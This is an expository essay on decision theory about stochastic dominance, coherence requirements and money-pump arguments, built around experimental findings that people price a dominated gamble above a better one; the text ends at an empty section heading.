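# Coherence, Stochastic Dominance and the Evidence from How People Price Gambles

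## What dominance and coherence require, and what was observed

In decision theory, dominance is the principle that nobody should prefer one option to another that is at least as good in every respect and better in some. For example, suppose gamble G24 pays $96 with probability .95 and otherwise pays $24, while G0 pays $96 with the same probability and otherwise pays nothing. G24 is better, yet when people see such gambles one at a time, among many others, and put a money value on each, many of them value G0 more highly. Birnbaum, Coffey and colleagues discovered this pattern in *Utility Measurement* (1992), where more than half of their subjects showed it in two of three pricing tasks. The pattern nearly disappears when people see the two gambles together and pick one. Mellers, Weiss and Birnbaum, in *Violations of Dominance in Pricing Judgments* (1992), report a study by Birnbaum and Sutton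 in which only 5 of 72 people chose G0.

The two results seem contradictory, but whether they are depends on how prices relate to preferences and on what makes preferences coherent.

### Preferences, gambles and prices

To prefer A to B is to regard A as more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists understand preference this way, as a judgment that explains a person's choices. A rival view, popular among economists, equates preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. On the first view, a stated price and a direct choice are both evidence of one underlying judgment, and either may mislead. On the second, someone who puts a higher price on one gamble but chooses the other simply has conflicting dispositions. A ≻ B means that the person prefers A to B, A ~ B that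 they find the two equally good, and A ≿ B that they find A at least as good as B.

A gamble is an option whose payoff depends on chance. The notation (Y, p; X) stands for a gamble that pays Y with probability p and otherwise pays X, so G24 is ($96, .95; $24) and G0 is ($96, .95; $0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes gambles as lotteries, which attach probabilities to consequences, from gambles as acts, which attach consequences to possible states of the world. The expression ($96, .95; $24) describes a lottery because it gives the probabilities without naming the event that decides the payoff.

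The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person regards as exactly as good as the gamble. If someone finds a coin flip between $96 and nothing exactly as good as $24 in hand, their certainty equivalent is $24. This is half the gamble's expected value (its probability-weighted average payoff) of $48, but it need not be a mistake, because people may reasonably dislike risk. Birnbaum and colleagues remark that few people say they would pay more than $35 for this gamble.

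To find out what a gamble is worth to someone, experimenters usually ask for a price. The buying price is the most a person would pay to get the gamble, and the selling price is the least they would accept to give it up. Birnbaum and colleagues asked for both, in the form of advice to an imagined buyer or seller, and also for the "fair" price that a neutral judge would set. Buying and selling prices can differ without any mistake on anyone's part, because the seller already owns the gamble while the buyer has to part with money to get it. Let *w* be a person's wealth, *u* the value they place on each level of wealth, and E the average weighted by probability. For a gamble G, the selling price *s* and the buying price *b* then satisfy:

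*u*(*w* + *s*) = E[*u*(*w* + G)]

*u*(*w*) = E[*u*(*w* + G − *b*)]

The selling price is the certainty equivalent for a person with wealth *w*, and the buying price is the certainty equivalent for the same person when poorer by *b*. As Birnbaum and colleagues note, people's actual buying and selling prices are too far apart for wealth to explain the gap. Whatever explains the gap, it does not justify valuing G0 above G24. Replacing G0 with G24 in either equation raises the right-hand side, so the price must also rise to restore equality. A person might, without inconsistency, demand more for G0 as its owner than they would pay for G24 as a buyer. But the equations rule out a pricing violation, in which the person prices the dominated gamble, G0, above G24 when both are buying prices or both are selling prices.

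### Dominance state by state, and dominance in the odds

Suppose a single spinner settles both gambles. Its pointer stops in a large region 95% of the time and in a small region 5%.

| Where the pointer stops | Probability | G24 pays | G0 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large region | .95 | $96 | $96 |
| Small region | .05 | $24 | $0 |

G24 pays at least as much as G0 wherever the pointer stops, and it pays more in the small region. This is statewise dominance, in which one option does at least as well as another in every state of the world and better in at least one.

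Now give each gamble its own spinner, and let the two turn independently. There are four states instead of two.

| G24's spinner | G0's spinner | Probability | G24 pays | G0 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large region | Large region | .9025 | $96 | $96 |
| Large region | Small region | .0475 | $96 | $0 |
| Small region | Large region | .0475 | $24 | $96 |
| Small region | Small region | .0025 | $24 | $0 |

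In the third row, G0 pays $72 more than G24, so G24 no longer has statewise dominance, although neither gamble's odds or prizes have changed. G24 still has a more general advantage in the chance of winning at least a given amount.

| Chance of winning at least | G24 | G0 |
|---|---|---|
| $24 | 1 | .95 |
| $96 | .95 | .95 |

Gamble A stochastically dominates gamble B if, for every amount *x*, A has at least as high a chance as B of paying *x* or more, and for some *x*, a higher chance. In symbols, P(A ≥ *x*) ≥ P(B ≥ *x*) for every *x*, with a strict inequality for some *x*. Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance, but the two-spinner case shows that the converse is false.

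Mellers and colleagues draw the same distinction, and reserve the word "dominance" for comparisons between corresponding outcomes. Their subjects, though, valued each gamble by itself, and a price for G0 has no obvious connection with the spinner that settles G24. But if a person's prices depend only on the odds and the prizes, they will be the same when one spinner settles both gambles, and G0 will then have the higher price while paying less in one state and more in none. This largely answers the objection, which someone who accepted only the statewise principle could raise, that a pricing violation breaks no rule until the gambles share a spinner.

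### The other coherence requirements

Respect for dominance belongs to a family of coherence requirements, conditions on how a person's preferences fit together. Completeness is the condition that the person can compare any two options:

A ≿ B or B ≿ A

Transitivity is the condition that these comparisons line up in an order:

if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C

Independence concerns mixtures. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, should leave the preference between them as it was, for any *p* above 0:

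A ≿ B if and only if *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≿ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C

Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational preference under uncertainty, ranks gambles by the average of the utilities of their prizes, where each utility counts in proportion to its probability:

A ≿ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(G) = Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how these conditions are related. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and a further condition called continuity exactly when some utility function *u* exists that makes the expected utility formula true of them. (Continuity is the condition that if B lies between A and C in a person's preferences, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.)

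For G24 and G0 the calculation is short, because the chance of $96 is common to both and cancels:

EU(G24) − EU(G0) = .05 × [*u*($24) − *u*($0)]

The difference is positive for anyone who prefers $24 to nothing, whatever their attitude to risk. Independence gives the same ranking without using utilities, because the two gambles differ only in a 5% chance that pays $24 in G24 and $0 in G0.

Independence is also the most disputed of these conditions, so it matters that dominance can hold without it. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence in the 1950s. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair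 with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so independence rules out this combination of preferences. Neither pair contains a dominated option. The encyclopedia's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that many of the theories economists built to accommodate Allais's pattern give up independence but keep stochastic dominance. Those theories still rule out preferring G0 to G24, so relaxing expected utility in the usual way does not justify the pricing violations.

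### How two prices and one choice make a cycle

Suppose that a person prices G0 at $80 and G24 at $74, and that both figures are certainty equivalents. Take a sum between them, such as $77. The person finds G0 exactly as good as $80, so they prefer G0 to $77. They find G24 exactly as good as $74, so they prefer $77 to G24. If their preferences were transitive, they would have to prefer G0 to G24, against dominance. But offered the two gambles together they take G24, and the result is a circle:

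G24 ≻ G0 ≻ $77 ≻ G24

No transitive set of preferences contains all three links. Birnbaum (1992), in *Violations of Monotonicity and Contextual Effects in Choice-Based Certainty Equivalents*, stated the cycle with an unspecified sum of money between the two gambles. He also checked that the two links through money do not depend on people's skill at naming prices. When subjects instead chose between each gamble and a list of sure amounts, they still required more money, on average, in place of G0 than in place of G24. Birnbaum nonetheless thought it unlikely that a single person would go on holding all three preferences. If someone did, and would pay a little for each trade to something they preferred, a trader could return them to the gamble they started with, minus the payments. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses schemes of this kind to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

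Psychologists already knew that people's prices and choices can disagree. In the classic preference reversal, first reported in 1971, people put a higher price on a long shot, such as a 5% chance of $96, than on a likely small win, such as an 80% chance of $6, but then choose the likely win. Those two gambles have the same expected value and neither dominates the other, so an observer cannot tell whether to distrust the price or the choice. G24, however, dominates G0, so if either response is a mistake, it is the price.

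The weak point in the derivation is its first assumption, that the prices are certainty equivalents. A subject who misreads a display, rounds carelessly or bids low out of habit states a price that is not a certainty equivalent. A deeper doubt concerns completeness, which many philosophers do not think rationality requires. A person may have no exact certainty equivalent for G0, only a range of amounts, perhaps from $70 to $85, that seem neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the gamble. If G24 has a similar range, then prices of $80 for G0 and $74 for G24 could be arbitrary picks from overlapping ranges and not reflect a preference for G0. But arbitrary picks should favour G24 at least as often as G0, and in two of the three original pricing tasks the prices did not.

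### What people do, what they stand by, and what they ought to do

Findings about prices are descriptive claims about how people in fact choose or judge, whereas dominance and transitivity, as decision theorists defend them, are normative claims about how a person ought rationally to choose. These norms require only that a person's preferences be coherent, whatever the person's aims. Gustafsson points out that freely losing money is not irrational if you do not prefer having more of it. G0 is the wrong gamble to favour only for people who would rather have $24 than nothing, which presumably includes nearly everyone in these experiments.

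A further question is whether people would stand by what they did once they saw it clearly. Many people who find independence compelling in the abstract still see nothing irrational in Allais's pattern of choices. But in the case of G0, when Mellers and colleagues showed paid subjects that they had priced the worse gamble higher, all but one declined to defend their pricing. That is a reason to treat the two violations as psychologically different, since Allais's pattern looks like a considered attitude and the G0 pricing looks like a slip.

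It does not yet show that anyone must obey dominance. People can disown a judgment because an experimenter has made them feel foolish, and they can stand by a confused one. Nearly everyone chose G24 over G0, but that is also only a fact about what people do. We would still need an argument for why they must choose that way.

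## Arguments that a rational agent must respect dominance

The main argument for stochastic dominance starts from statewise dominance, which few philosophers dispute, and adds the idea that only the chances of the outcomes matter. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) gives an example with two tickets on the flip of a fair coin. A Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and a Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. We can add a third ticket, which pays $2 on heads.

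| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | $1 | $0 |
| Tails ticket | $0 | $2 |
| Third ticket | $2 | $0 |

The third ticket statewise dominates the Heads ticket, but the Tails ticket does not, because it pays less than the Heads ticket if the coin lands heads. The Tails ticket and the third ticket both offer an even chance of $2 and an even chance of nothing. If only the chances matter, these two tickets are equally good, so the Tails ticket is also better than the Heads ticket.

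The general argument runs as follows, for any gambles A and B where A stochastically dominates B.

1. If one gamble statewise dominates another, a rational person prefers it.
2. If two gambles give every outcome the same probability, a rational person finds them equally good.
3. Some gambles A′ and B′ have the same probabilities as A and B, and A′ statewise dominates B′.
4. So A ~ A′ ≻ B′ ~ B, and by transitivity A ≻ B.

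For step 1, Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, argues that when A is sure to turn out at least as well as B, every point in favour of B is at least as strong a point in favour of A. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, goes further and treats dominance as the most basic preference that rationality requires. Statewise dominance applies only where the choice doesn't change the probabilities of the states, as with coins and spinners. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, illustrate this with a fatalist who hears an air-raid siren. The fatalist reasons that they will either die in the raid or survive it, and that either way they would rather not sit in an uncomfortable shelter. The reasoning fails because sheltering changes the chance of dying.

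Step 2 is more open to doubt. A gambler might enjoy seeing the coin land heads, so that $2 with heads is worth more to them than $2 with tails. Tarsney answers that these are then two different outcomes, which a full description of the tickets should list separately. The drawback of this answer is that a determined person could explain away almost any violation by finding some difference between the states and writing it into the outcomes. But this would be hard to do for G24 and G0, which as lotteries consist only of prizes and probabilities.

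Step 3 is a mathematical result. For money prizes, we can divide the possibilities into *n* equally likely states and list each gamble's prizes from worst to best. With 20 states, this lines up G24 and G0 just as the single spinner did. Suppose A stochastically dominates B but A′ pays less than B′ in some state *k*, where B′ pays *x*. Then B′ pays at least *x* in at least *n* − *k* + 1 states (state *k* and all later ones), while A′ does so in at most *n* − *k*. B would then have the higher chance of paying at least *x*, which contradicts the assumption that A stochastically dominates B.

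### What all expected-utility maximisers agree on

A theorem gives a second route to the same requirement. A stochastically dominates B exactly when every expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money to less prefers A to B. To see why, list the possible prizes of both gambles in increasing order, *x*₀, *x*₁, and so on. The expected utility of a gamble G is then the utility of the lowest prize plus a series of steps:

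EU(G) = *u*(*x*₀) + Σ [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)] × P(G ≥ *x*ᵢ)

Each step up from one prize to the next counts in proportion to the chance of getting at least that far. Subtracting one gamble from the other gives

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)] × [P(A ≥ *x*ᵢ) − P(B ≥ *x*ᵢ)]

The first bracket is always positive for someone who likes money. If A stochastically dominates B, the second bracket is never negative and is positive at least once, so that person prefers A. Conversely, if A has a lower chance than B of reaching some prize, a person who cares a great deal about reaching that prize and hardly at all about the other steps prefers B.

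For the two tickets, the step from $0 to $1 contributes nothing, because both tickets have an even chance of paying at least $1. The step from $1 to $2 contributes .5 × [*u*($2) − *u*($1)], which is positive for everyone. By contrast, a coin flip between $96 and nothing is more likely than a sure $24 to pay at least $96 but less likely to pay at least $24, so people with different utilities can reasonably disagree about which is better.

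The theorem shows that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must accept dominance. It gives someone who rejects the theory no reason to accept dominance, because the unanimous agreement it describes is among people who already accept independence.

### Dominance without independence

Independence, together with transitivity and a preference for more money, implies dominance. One can turn the worse gamble into the better one by replacing prizes with larger prizes, one portion of probability at a time, and independence approves each replacement. The implication does not run the other way. The economist John Quiggin in 1982, and later the philosopher Lara Buchak in a theory of rational preference called risk-weighted expected utility, changed the formula above in one place:

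V(G) = *u*(*x*₀) + Σ [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)] × *r*(P(G ≥ *x*ᵢ))

The function *r* gives the weight a person puts on a chance of doing better, and it rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If *r*(*p*) is below *p*, the person is cautious in a way that the utilities do not capture. Because *r* applies to the chance of getting each prize or a better one, and a higher chance always gets a higher weight, a stochastically dominant gamble still has the higher value.

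This is enough to explain Allais's pattern. Suppose *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.25 and utility equals dollars. The sure $2,400 is worth 2,400, while the lottery with a 1% chance of nothing is worth about 2,395. In the other pair, the 33% chance of $2,500 is worth about 625 and the 34% chance of $2,400 about 623. Someone with these values makes both popular choices and so violates independence. But they still respect dominance when comparing G24 and G0, which they value at about 91.5 and 90.0.

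Other ways of weighting probabilities do break dominance. Suppose a person weights the probability of each prize separately, so that

V(G) = Σ *w*(*p*ᵢ)*u*(*x*ᵢ)

and suppose that a probability of .5 gets a weight of .4. With utility again equal to dollars, a coin flip between $100 and $101 has a value of .4 × 100 + .4 × 101 = 80.4. The person would rather have $90 than a gamble that cannot pay less than $100.

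Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who proposed prospect theory in 1979, used separate weights of this kind but limited the resulting violations of dominance in two ways. First, when every prize in a gamble is a gain, the person treats the smallest prize as certain and weights only the chance of winning more. The coin flip is then worth 100 + .4 × 1 = 100.4. Second, before valuing any options, people go through an editing stage in which they discard those that they see are dominated.

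The special rule does not prevent every violation. Suppose probabilities of .05 and .10 have weights of .10 and .15, in keeping with the finding that people overweight small chances. A 10% chance of $100 is then worth 15, while a plainly worse gamble, with a 5% chance of $100, a 5% chance of $99 and otherwise nothing, is worth 19.9. Someone who saw the two together would discard the worse gamble in editing. But they would still prefer it to $17, and prefer $17 to the better gamble. These preferences form a cycle with the same structure as the one through G24, G0 and $77. Tarsney reports that the original theory's violations of stochastic dominance were a large part of why it was replaced by cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman built on the rank-dependent formula in 1992.

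Separate weighting cannot explain how people price G0, however. Both gambles attach the same weight to $96, and the remaining 5% adds value only to G24. In a theory that predicts the pricing violation, the weight of a probability must depend on the prize that goes with it.

### Can regret be a reason?

Step 2, that only the probabilities of outcomes matter, holds in all of these theories but not in regret theory, which economists developed in the early 1980s. In regret theory, the value of a prize can depend on what the rejected gamble would have paid in the same state. Suppose a wheel is equally likely to stop on red, green or blue.

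| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Gamble B | $21 | $31 | $11 |

Gamble B stochastically dominates A, because its prizes in order are $11, $21 and $31. But someone who chooses B misses out on $19 if the wheel stops on blue, whereas someone who chooses A never misses out on more than $11. If regret grows with the square of the amount missed, the average regret is about 81 for A and 120 for B. A person who cares enough about avoiding regret has some reason to take A.

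The wish to avoid regret gives people no reason to take a statewise dominated gamble, because only the person who takes it can later discover that the other gamble would have paid more. Avoiding regret is therefore a reason to respect statewise dominance, even when it is a reason to violate stochastic dominance. Quiggin (1990), in *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory*, showed that regret-based preferences must in general violate stochastic dominance but obey a rule stricter than statewise dominance.

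The conflict also depends on which prizes of A and B occur together. If A and B have separate wheels, so that any prize of one can occur with any prize of the other, the average regret is about 76 for choosing A and 58 for choosing B. This difference reflects a general pattern, because two independent gambles with identical odds are equally likely to cause regret, and improving the odds of one reduces the regret of choosing it and increases the regret of rejecting it. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, likewise find that a fairly general regret criterion is consistent with stochastic dominance for independent lotteries.

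Whether regret leads people to choose dominated gambles is a question for experiments. As a justification for choosing them, regret faces the same reply that Tarsney gives to the gambler who likes heads. If missing $19 hurts, then winning $11 while knowing that one could have had $30 is worse than simply winning $11. Once the hurt is counted as part of the outcome, B no longer stochastically dominates A, and the person who takes A does not violate dominance. This reply also limits the rule for money prizes, because anyone who applies it to dollar amounts alone has to assume that nothing else about the outcome matters to the chooser. That assumption is easy to grant for people who price one gamble at a time, since they have no rejected gamble to regret.

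### Prizes that a person cannot rank

A different challenge to step 2 comes from incomplete preferences. Bales and colleagues describe someone who has no preference between bowling and a picnic, then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. If the two outings had been exactly equally good, the increase would make bowling preferable, but many people would still have no preference. They have what Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call a preferential gap, which a small improvement to one option does not remove.

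The philosopher Caspar Hare showed in 2010 that such gaps create a problem for stochastic dominance. In Francis and Gustafsson's version of the case, a person has a preferential gap between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet, and must choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet, with $1 more | Lawyer, with $1 more |

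The sweetened gamble gives the same chance of each career, with an extra dollar, so it stochastically dominates the plain one. Yet the person knows that, however the coin lands, they will not prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain gamble's. A principle that Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality then permits the person not to prefer the sweetened gamble. Philosophers call cases like this opaque sweetening.

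Bales and colleagues defend a principle similar to Statewise Maximality, and accept that it means giving up step 2. In a simpler case, the coin decides the career and the person decides only whether to take a dollar as well. Clearly they should take it. The probabilities are the same as before, but Bales and colleagues hold that the cases differ, because here the dollar makes things better whichever way the coin lands.

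Hare's direct argument for taking the sweetened option is that the extra dollar is a reason to take it and there is no reason to take the other. Bales and colleagues reply that one cannot count the parts of an outcome separately in this way. They imagine two boxes, with a coin toss deciding which holds a voucher for a suit shop and which holds a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The right-hand box also holds a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the left-hand box holds the casual voucher and each box also contains a suit. A suit with casual clothes is far better than anything else on offer, so a person should take the left-hand box, even though a list of the separate items and their chances shows only an extra dollar on the right. This is a good objection to Hare's way of counting reasons, but it does not apply to stochastic dominance, because the left-hand box has the better chance of the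 best combination and so is not dominated.

One argument for Statewise Maximality is that you may defer to your better-informed self, who will know how the coin landed and will not prefer the sweetened result. Francis and Gustafsson point out that such deference fails elsewhere. If you must choose between a prize with a bonus on heads and the same prize with a bonus on tails, you should be indifferent now, although your informed self certainly won't be. Similarly, your informed self would rather have bet on the right side of a coin than not have bet, but betting can still be foolish.

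Another argument is that gambles matter only for their outcomes, so a state in which neither outcome is preferred should count in favor of neither gamble. Francis and Gustafsson show that a strict version of this idea leads to cycles. Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A, and suppose there is a preferential gap between B and each of them.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
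| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 in state 1, and neither has the preferred outcome in the other states. Gamble 2 beats gamble 3, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1, in the same way. Ralf Bader, who defended stochastic dominance in these cases in 2018, had tried to construct such a cycle, but his published example does not quite produce one. Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking instead at what makes the outcomes attractive. The plain and sweetened gambles are equally good for fulfilment, since each gives an even chance of the poet's life, and the sweetened one is better for money.

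They also give a positive argument, which adds a third outcome that is worse than the other two in every way. For example, the two unrankable outcomes could be an apple and an orange, and the third could be poison. If a coin toss decides between the apple and the poison, nobody should care which one heads brings, and the same holds for the orange and the poison. They then consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

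| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping the poison with a piece of fruit, so the person should be indifferent between adjacent gambles and, by transitivity, between gambles 1 and 4. Those two differ only in which of the first two states brings the apple and which the orange, so the person should be indifferent to that swap too. By the same reasoning, with careers in place of fruit, the person should be indifferent between the plain gamble and its reverse, and the sweetened gamble is better than the reverse in every state.

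The argument uses the sure-thing principle, the version of independence for gambles over states, to ignore the states where neighbouring gambles have the same outcome. Someone who has given up independence because of Allais's pattern cannot use this argument, so the defence of dominance is less secure here than for prizes in money. But this does not justify pricing G0 above G24, because even a person with no exact price for either gamble can rank $96, $24 and nothing.

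### Repairing the definition

Step 3 also fails when a person cannot rank all the outcomes. Russell found counterexamples to a claim that Easwaran, Bader and Tarsney had each made, that any stochastically dominant gamble can be rearranged to dominate statewise. In one, Inga wants good coffee and a relaxed place to write, and cannot rank having only the coffee against having only the place to write. She can go to the Percolator, which is excellent but often closed, or to Quixote's, which is open but unreliable.

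| | Both | Coffee only | Relaxed place only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percolator | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Quixote's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

By the usual definition, the Percolator stochastically dominates Quixote's. It gives Inga a higher chance of getting both coffee and a relaxed place, the same 2/3 chance of something at least as good as coffee only, and the same 2/3 chance of something at least as good as a relaxed place only. But if getting neither would ruin her day, she should go to Quixote's. No rearrangement of outcomes across states could make the Percolator at least as good in every state, since it gives her neither a third of the time and Quixote's never does.

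The natural remedy is to compare how likely the options are to land in sets of outcomes, as well as comparing them on single outcomes. Each set must include every outcome at least as good as any of its members. The set "coffee, a relaxed place, or both" has a probability of 2/3 at the Percolator and 1 at Quixote's, so the Percolator no longer dominates. Russell shows that this definition can still fail when the values are exotic enough. Lexy cares about love and money, but any increase in love matters more to her than any amount of money. Her amount of love will be a random point between 0 and 1 whatever she does, and there is a $100 bill on the ground. Because any exact amount of love has probability zero, picking up the bill does not change her chance of landing in any of these sets. The remedied definition therefore implies, absurdly, that leaving the bill is at least as good as taking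 it.

Russell repairs the definition by building the rearrangement into it. A stochastically dominates B if their outcomes can be paired, consistently with the probabilities of each, so that A's outcome is at least as good as B's in every pair. The dominance is strict if no pairing also makes B's outcome at least as good as A's in every pair. Each of Lexy's outcomes with the $100 can be paired with the same amount of love without it, so taking the money dominates. For outcomes that real numbers can represent, such as sums of money, the old and new definitions agree, and G24 dominates G0 under both.

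With this definition, step 3 holds automatically, so the argument depends entirely on the first two steps and transitivity. The repair does not resolve opaque sweetening. Each career pairs with the same career plus a dollar, so the sweetened gamble still dominates, and anyone who agrees with Bales and colleagues will still reject the claim that only probabilities matter.

### Could dominance be nearly all there is?

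Most decision theorists treat dominance as a minimum requirement that a fuller theory should add to. Tarsney proposes that it may be almost enough by itself. On his view, an option is rationally permissible if and only if no available option stochastically dominates it. At first this seems far too lenient. It does not require a rescuer to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10, because the first option does not dominate the second, which has the better chance of saving at least 10.

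Tarsney's answer is that people are also uncertain about things their choice does not affect. Suppose that an option will save two lives or cause one death, with equal probability, and the alternative is to do nothing. Considered alone, neither dominates. But suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world, is unsure how much there is already, and counts each life as one unit. For any total *x*, acting raises the chance of reaching *x* if the existing total is up to two units short, and lowers it if the existing total is less than one unit over. The net change is

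.5 × P(*x* − 2 ≤ existing total < *x*) − .5 × P(*x* ≤ existing total < *x* + 1)

The first range is twice as wide as the second. If the agent's uncertainty is spread evenly enough that the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within three units, the gain is larger than the loss for every *x*, so acting stochastically dominates doing nothing.

With enough uncertainty of this kind, dominance ranks options almost as expected value does. Much more uncertainty is needed when the expected value depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, and Tarsney counts this as an advantage. He wants a theory that recommends sensible risks without requiring anyone to give up a large, likely good for a tiny chance of an astronomical one.

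The proposal relies on strong assumptions about the background uncertainty. It must be wide, be independent of the choice, have tails that do not thin out too fast, and concern something the agent cares about. An agent who cares only about the people around them may have no such uncertainty, and dominance would then again permit them to do nearly everything. It is also odd that doubts about distant matters should determine whether one may decline a local gamble, and Tarsney grants that this seems implausible at first.

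The argument for preferring G24 to G0 does not require any of this. If one gamble stochastically dominates another, it still does when the same independent uncertainty is added to both. A person who is unsure how much money they will have next year, or how much good there is in the world, therefore has just as much reason to prefer G24 as someone who knows.

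## Arguments from exploitation

People whose preferences are circular can lose money through trades they want to make. In the oldest example, which Gustafsson traces to a paper from 1955, a dean has three contracts for a job candidate: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, and the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, because the extra prestige costs only $500 each time. But they prefer the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays a lot more.

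The candidate starts with the contract for the full professorship, pays the dean $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. This is called a money pump. A money-pump argument is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational because an otherwise rational person who had them would pay for something they could have kept for free, even knowing in advance which offers were coming.

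### A pump built from two prices

Someone who prices G0 above G24 but picks G24 when the two are side by side also has circular preferences. Suppose this person owns G24 and values it at $74 and G0 at $86. A trader makes three offers before any spinner turns.

| Trade | The person gives | The person gets | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell G24 | G24 | $75 | +$75 |
| Buy G0 | $85 | G0 | −$10 |
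| Swap | G0 | G24 | −$10 |

The person sells G24 for a dollar more than they think it is worth, buys G0 for a dollar less than they think it is worth, and then exchanges G0 for a gamble they like better. They end with the gamble they started with and $10 less. The trader ends with no gamble and has made $10 without any risk.

This works only if the person will pay more for G0 than they demand for G24. Writing *b* for a buying price and *s* for a selling price, the condition is

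*b*(G0) > *s*(G24)

A pricing violation does not guarantee this, because it compares two buying prices or two selling prices. Suppose that a person would pay up to $60 for G24 and $66 for G0, and would sell them for no less than $74 and $80. Both pairs of prices violate dominance. But the trader would have to pay at least $74 for G24 and could charge at most $66 for G0, and so would lose at least $8. Subtracting *b*(G24) from both sides of the condition shows what matters:

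*b*(G0) − *b*(G24) > *s*(G24) − *b*(G24)

This pump works only if the person, as a buyer, overprices G0 by more than the gap between their selling and buying prices for G24. That gap is often wide, so the pump would not work on many people who violate dominance.

They can still be led into a bad deal. If the same person owned G0, they would refuse $79 for it, but they would swap it for G24 and then sell G24 for $75, which is $4 less than the offer they refused. The trader can do this only once, though, and has in effect bought G0, with its risk, for $75.

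### Victims who see the trades coming

One objection is that a sensible person would foresee the result of the trades. Suppose the person with values of $74 and $86 knows all three offers in advance. They can see that they will swap G0 for G24 at the end, so paying $85 for G0 amounts to paying $85 for G24, which they value at $74. They will therefore sell G24 for $75 and stop there, with no loss by their own standards.

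Gustafsson accepts this objection to the simple pump. A perfectly rational person can still lose money to a better-informed trader, so a convincing pump must work on someone who knows every offer and reasons backwards from the last one. Wlodek Rabinowicz described such a pump in 2000 and another in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001). Dougherty explains in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that the earlier pump works because the trader repeats any offer the victim refuses.

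With the two gambles, the trader makes exactly three offers, each of which depends on what the person holds at the time. The trader will buy G24 for $80, sell G0 for $80, or swap the person's G0 for G24 for a ten-cent fee. If the person refuses to sell G24 at the start, they will use the two remaining offers to sell G24 and buy G0. If they accept, they will make all three trades and finish with G24, minus ten cents. They prefer that to G0, so they accept.

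This reasoning requires the person to predict that they would choose rationally even after refusing an offer they should have accepted. But someone who has just made a mistake, or two in a row, has some reason to expect another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz returned to this problem twenty years later in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), and Gustafsson's book avoids it with the Upfront Money Pump. The person starts with G24 and receives the following offers in turn.

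| Offer | If the person accepts | If the person declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They pay ten cents, keep G24 and hear no more offers | They hear offer 2 |
| 2 | They swap G24 for G0 and hear no more offers | They hear offer 3 |
| 3 | They sell G24 for $80 | They keep G24 and pay nothing |

At offer 3 they would sell, since they value G24 at $74. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between G0 and $80, and they would take G0, which they value at $86. Offer 1 is a choice between G0 and G24 minus ten cents. They prefer G24 in a direct comparison, and ten cents is a small price for a 5% chance of $24, so they pay. They could have kept G24 for free by refusing all three offers.

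In this scheme every recommended choice ends the trading, so the person never has to predict what they would do after a mistake. If they could reach offer 3 without a mistake, they would sell, and they should have foreseen this and accepted offer 2. So nobody reaches offer 3 without a mistake. If they could reach offer 2 without a mistake, they would accept it, and they should have foreseen that and accepted offer 1. Declining offer 1 must therefore be a mistake. For preferences that don't change when a penny is added to every option, Gustafsson extends the scheme until the victim pays more than $1,000,000.

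Paying the ten cents is sensible, given what the person expects to do later. One might object that they never had the option of keeping G24 for free, since they can't make their future self turn down $80. Gustafsson replies that the argument is against the preferences, not the decision to pay. The only reason the person can't rely on their future self is that their preferences form a cycle.

### Sticking to a plan

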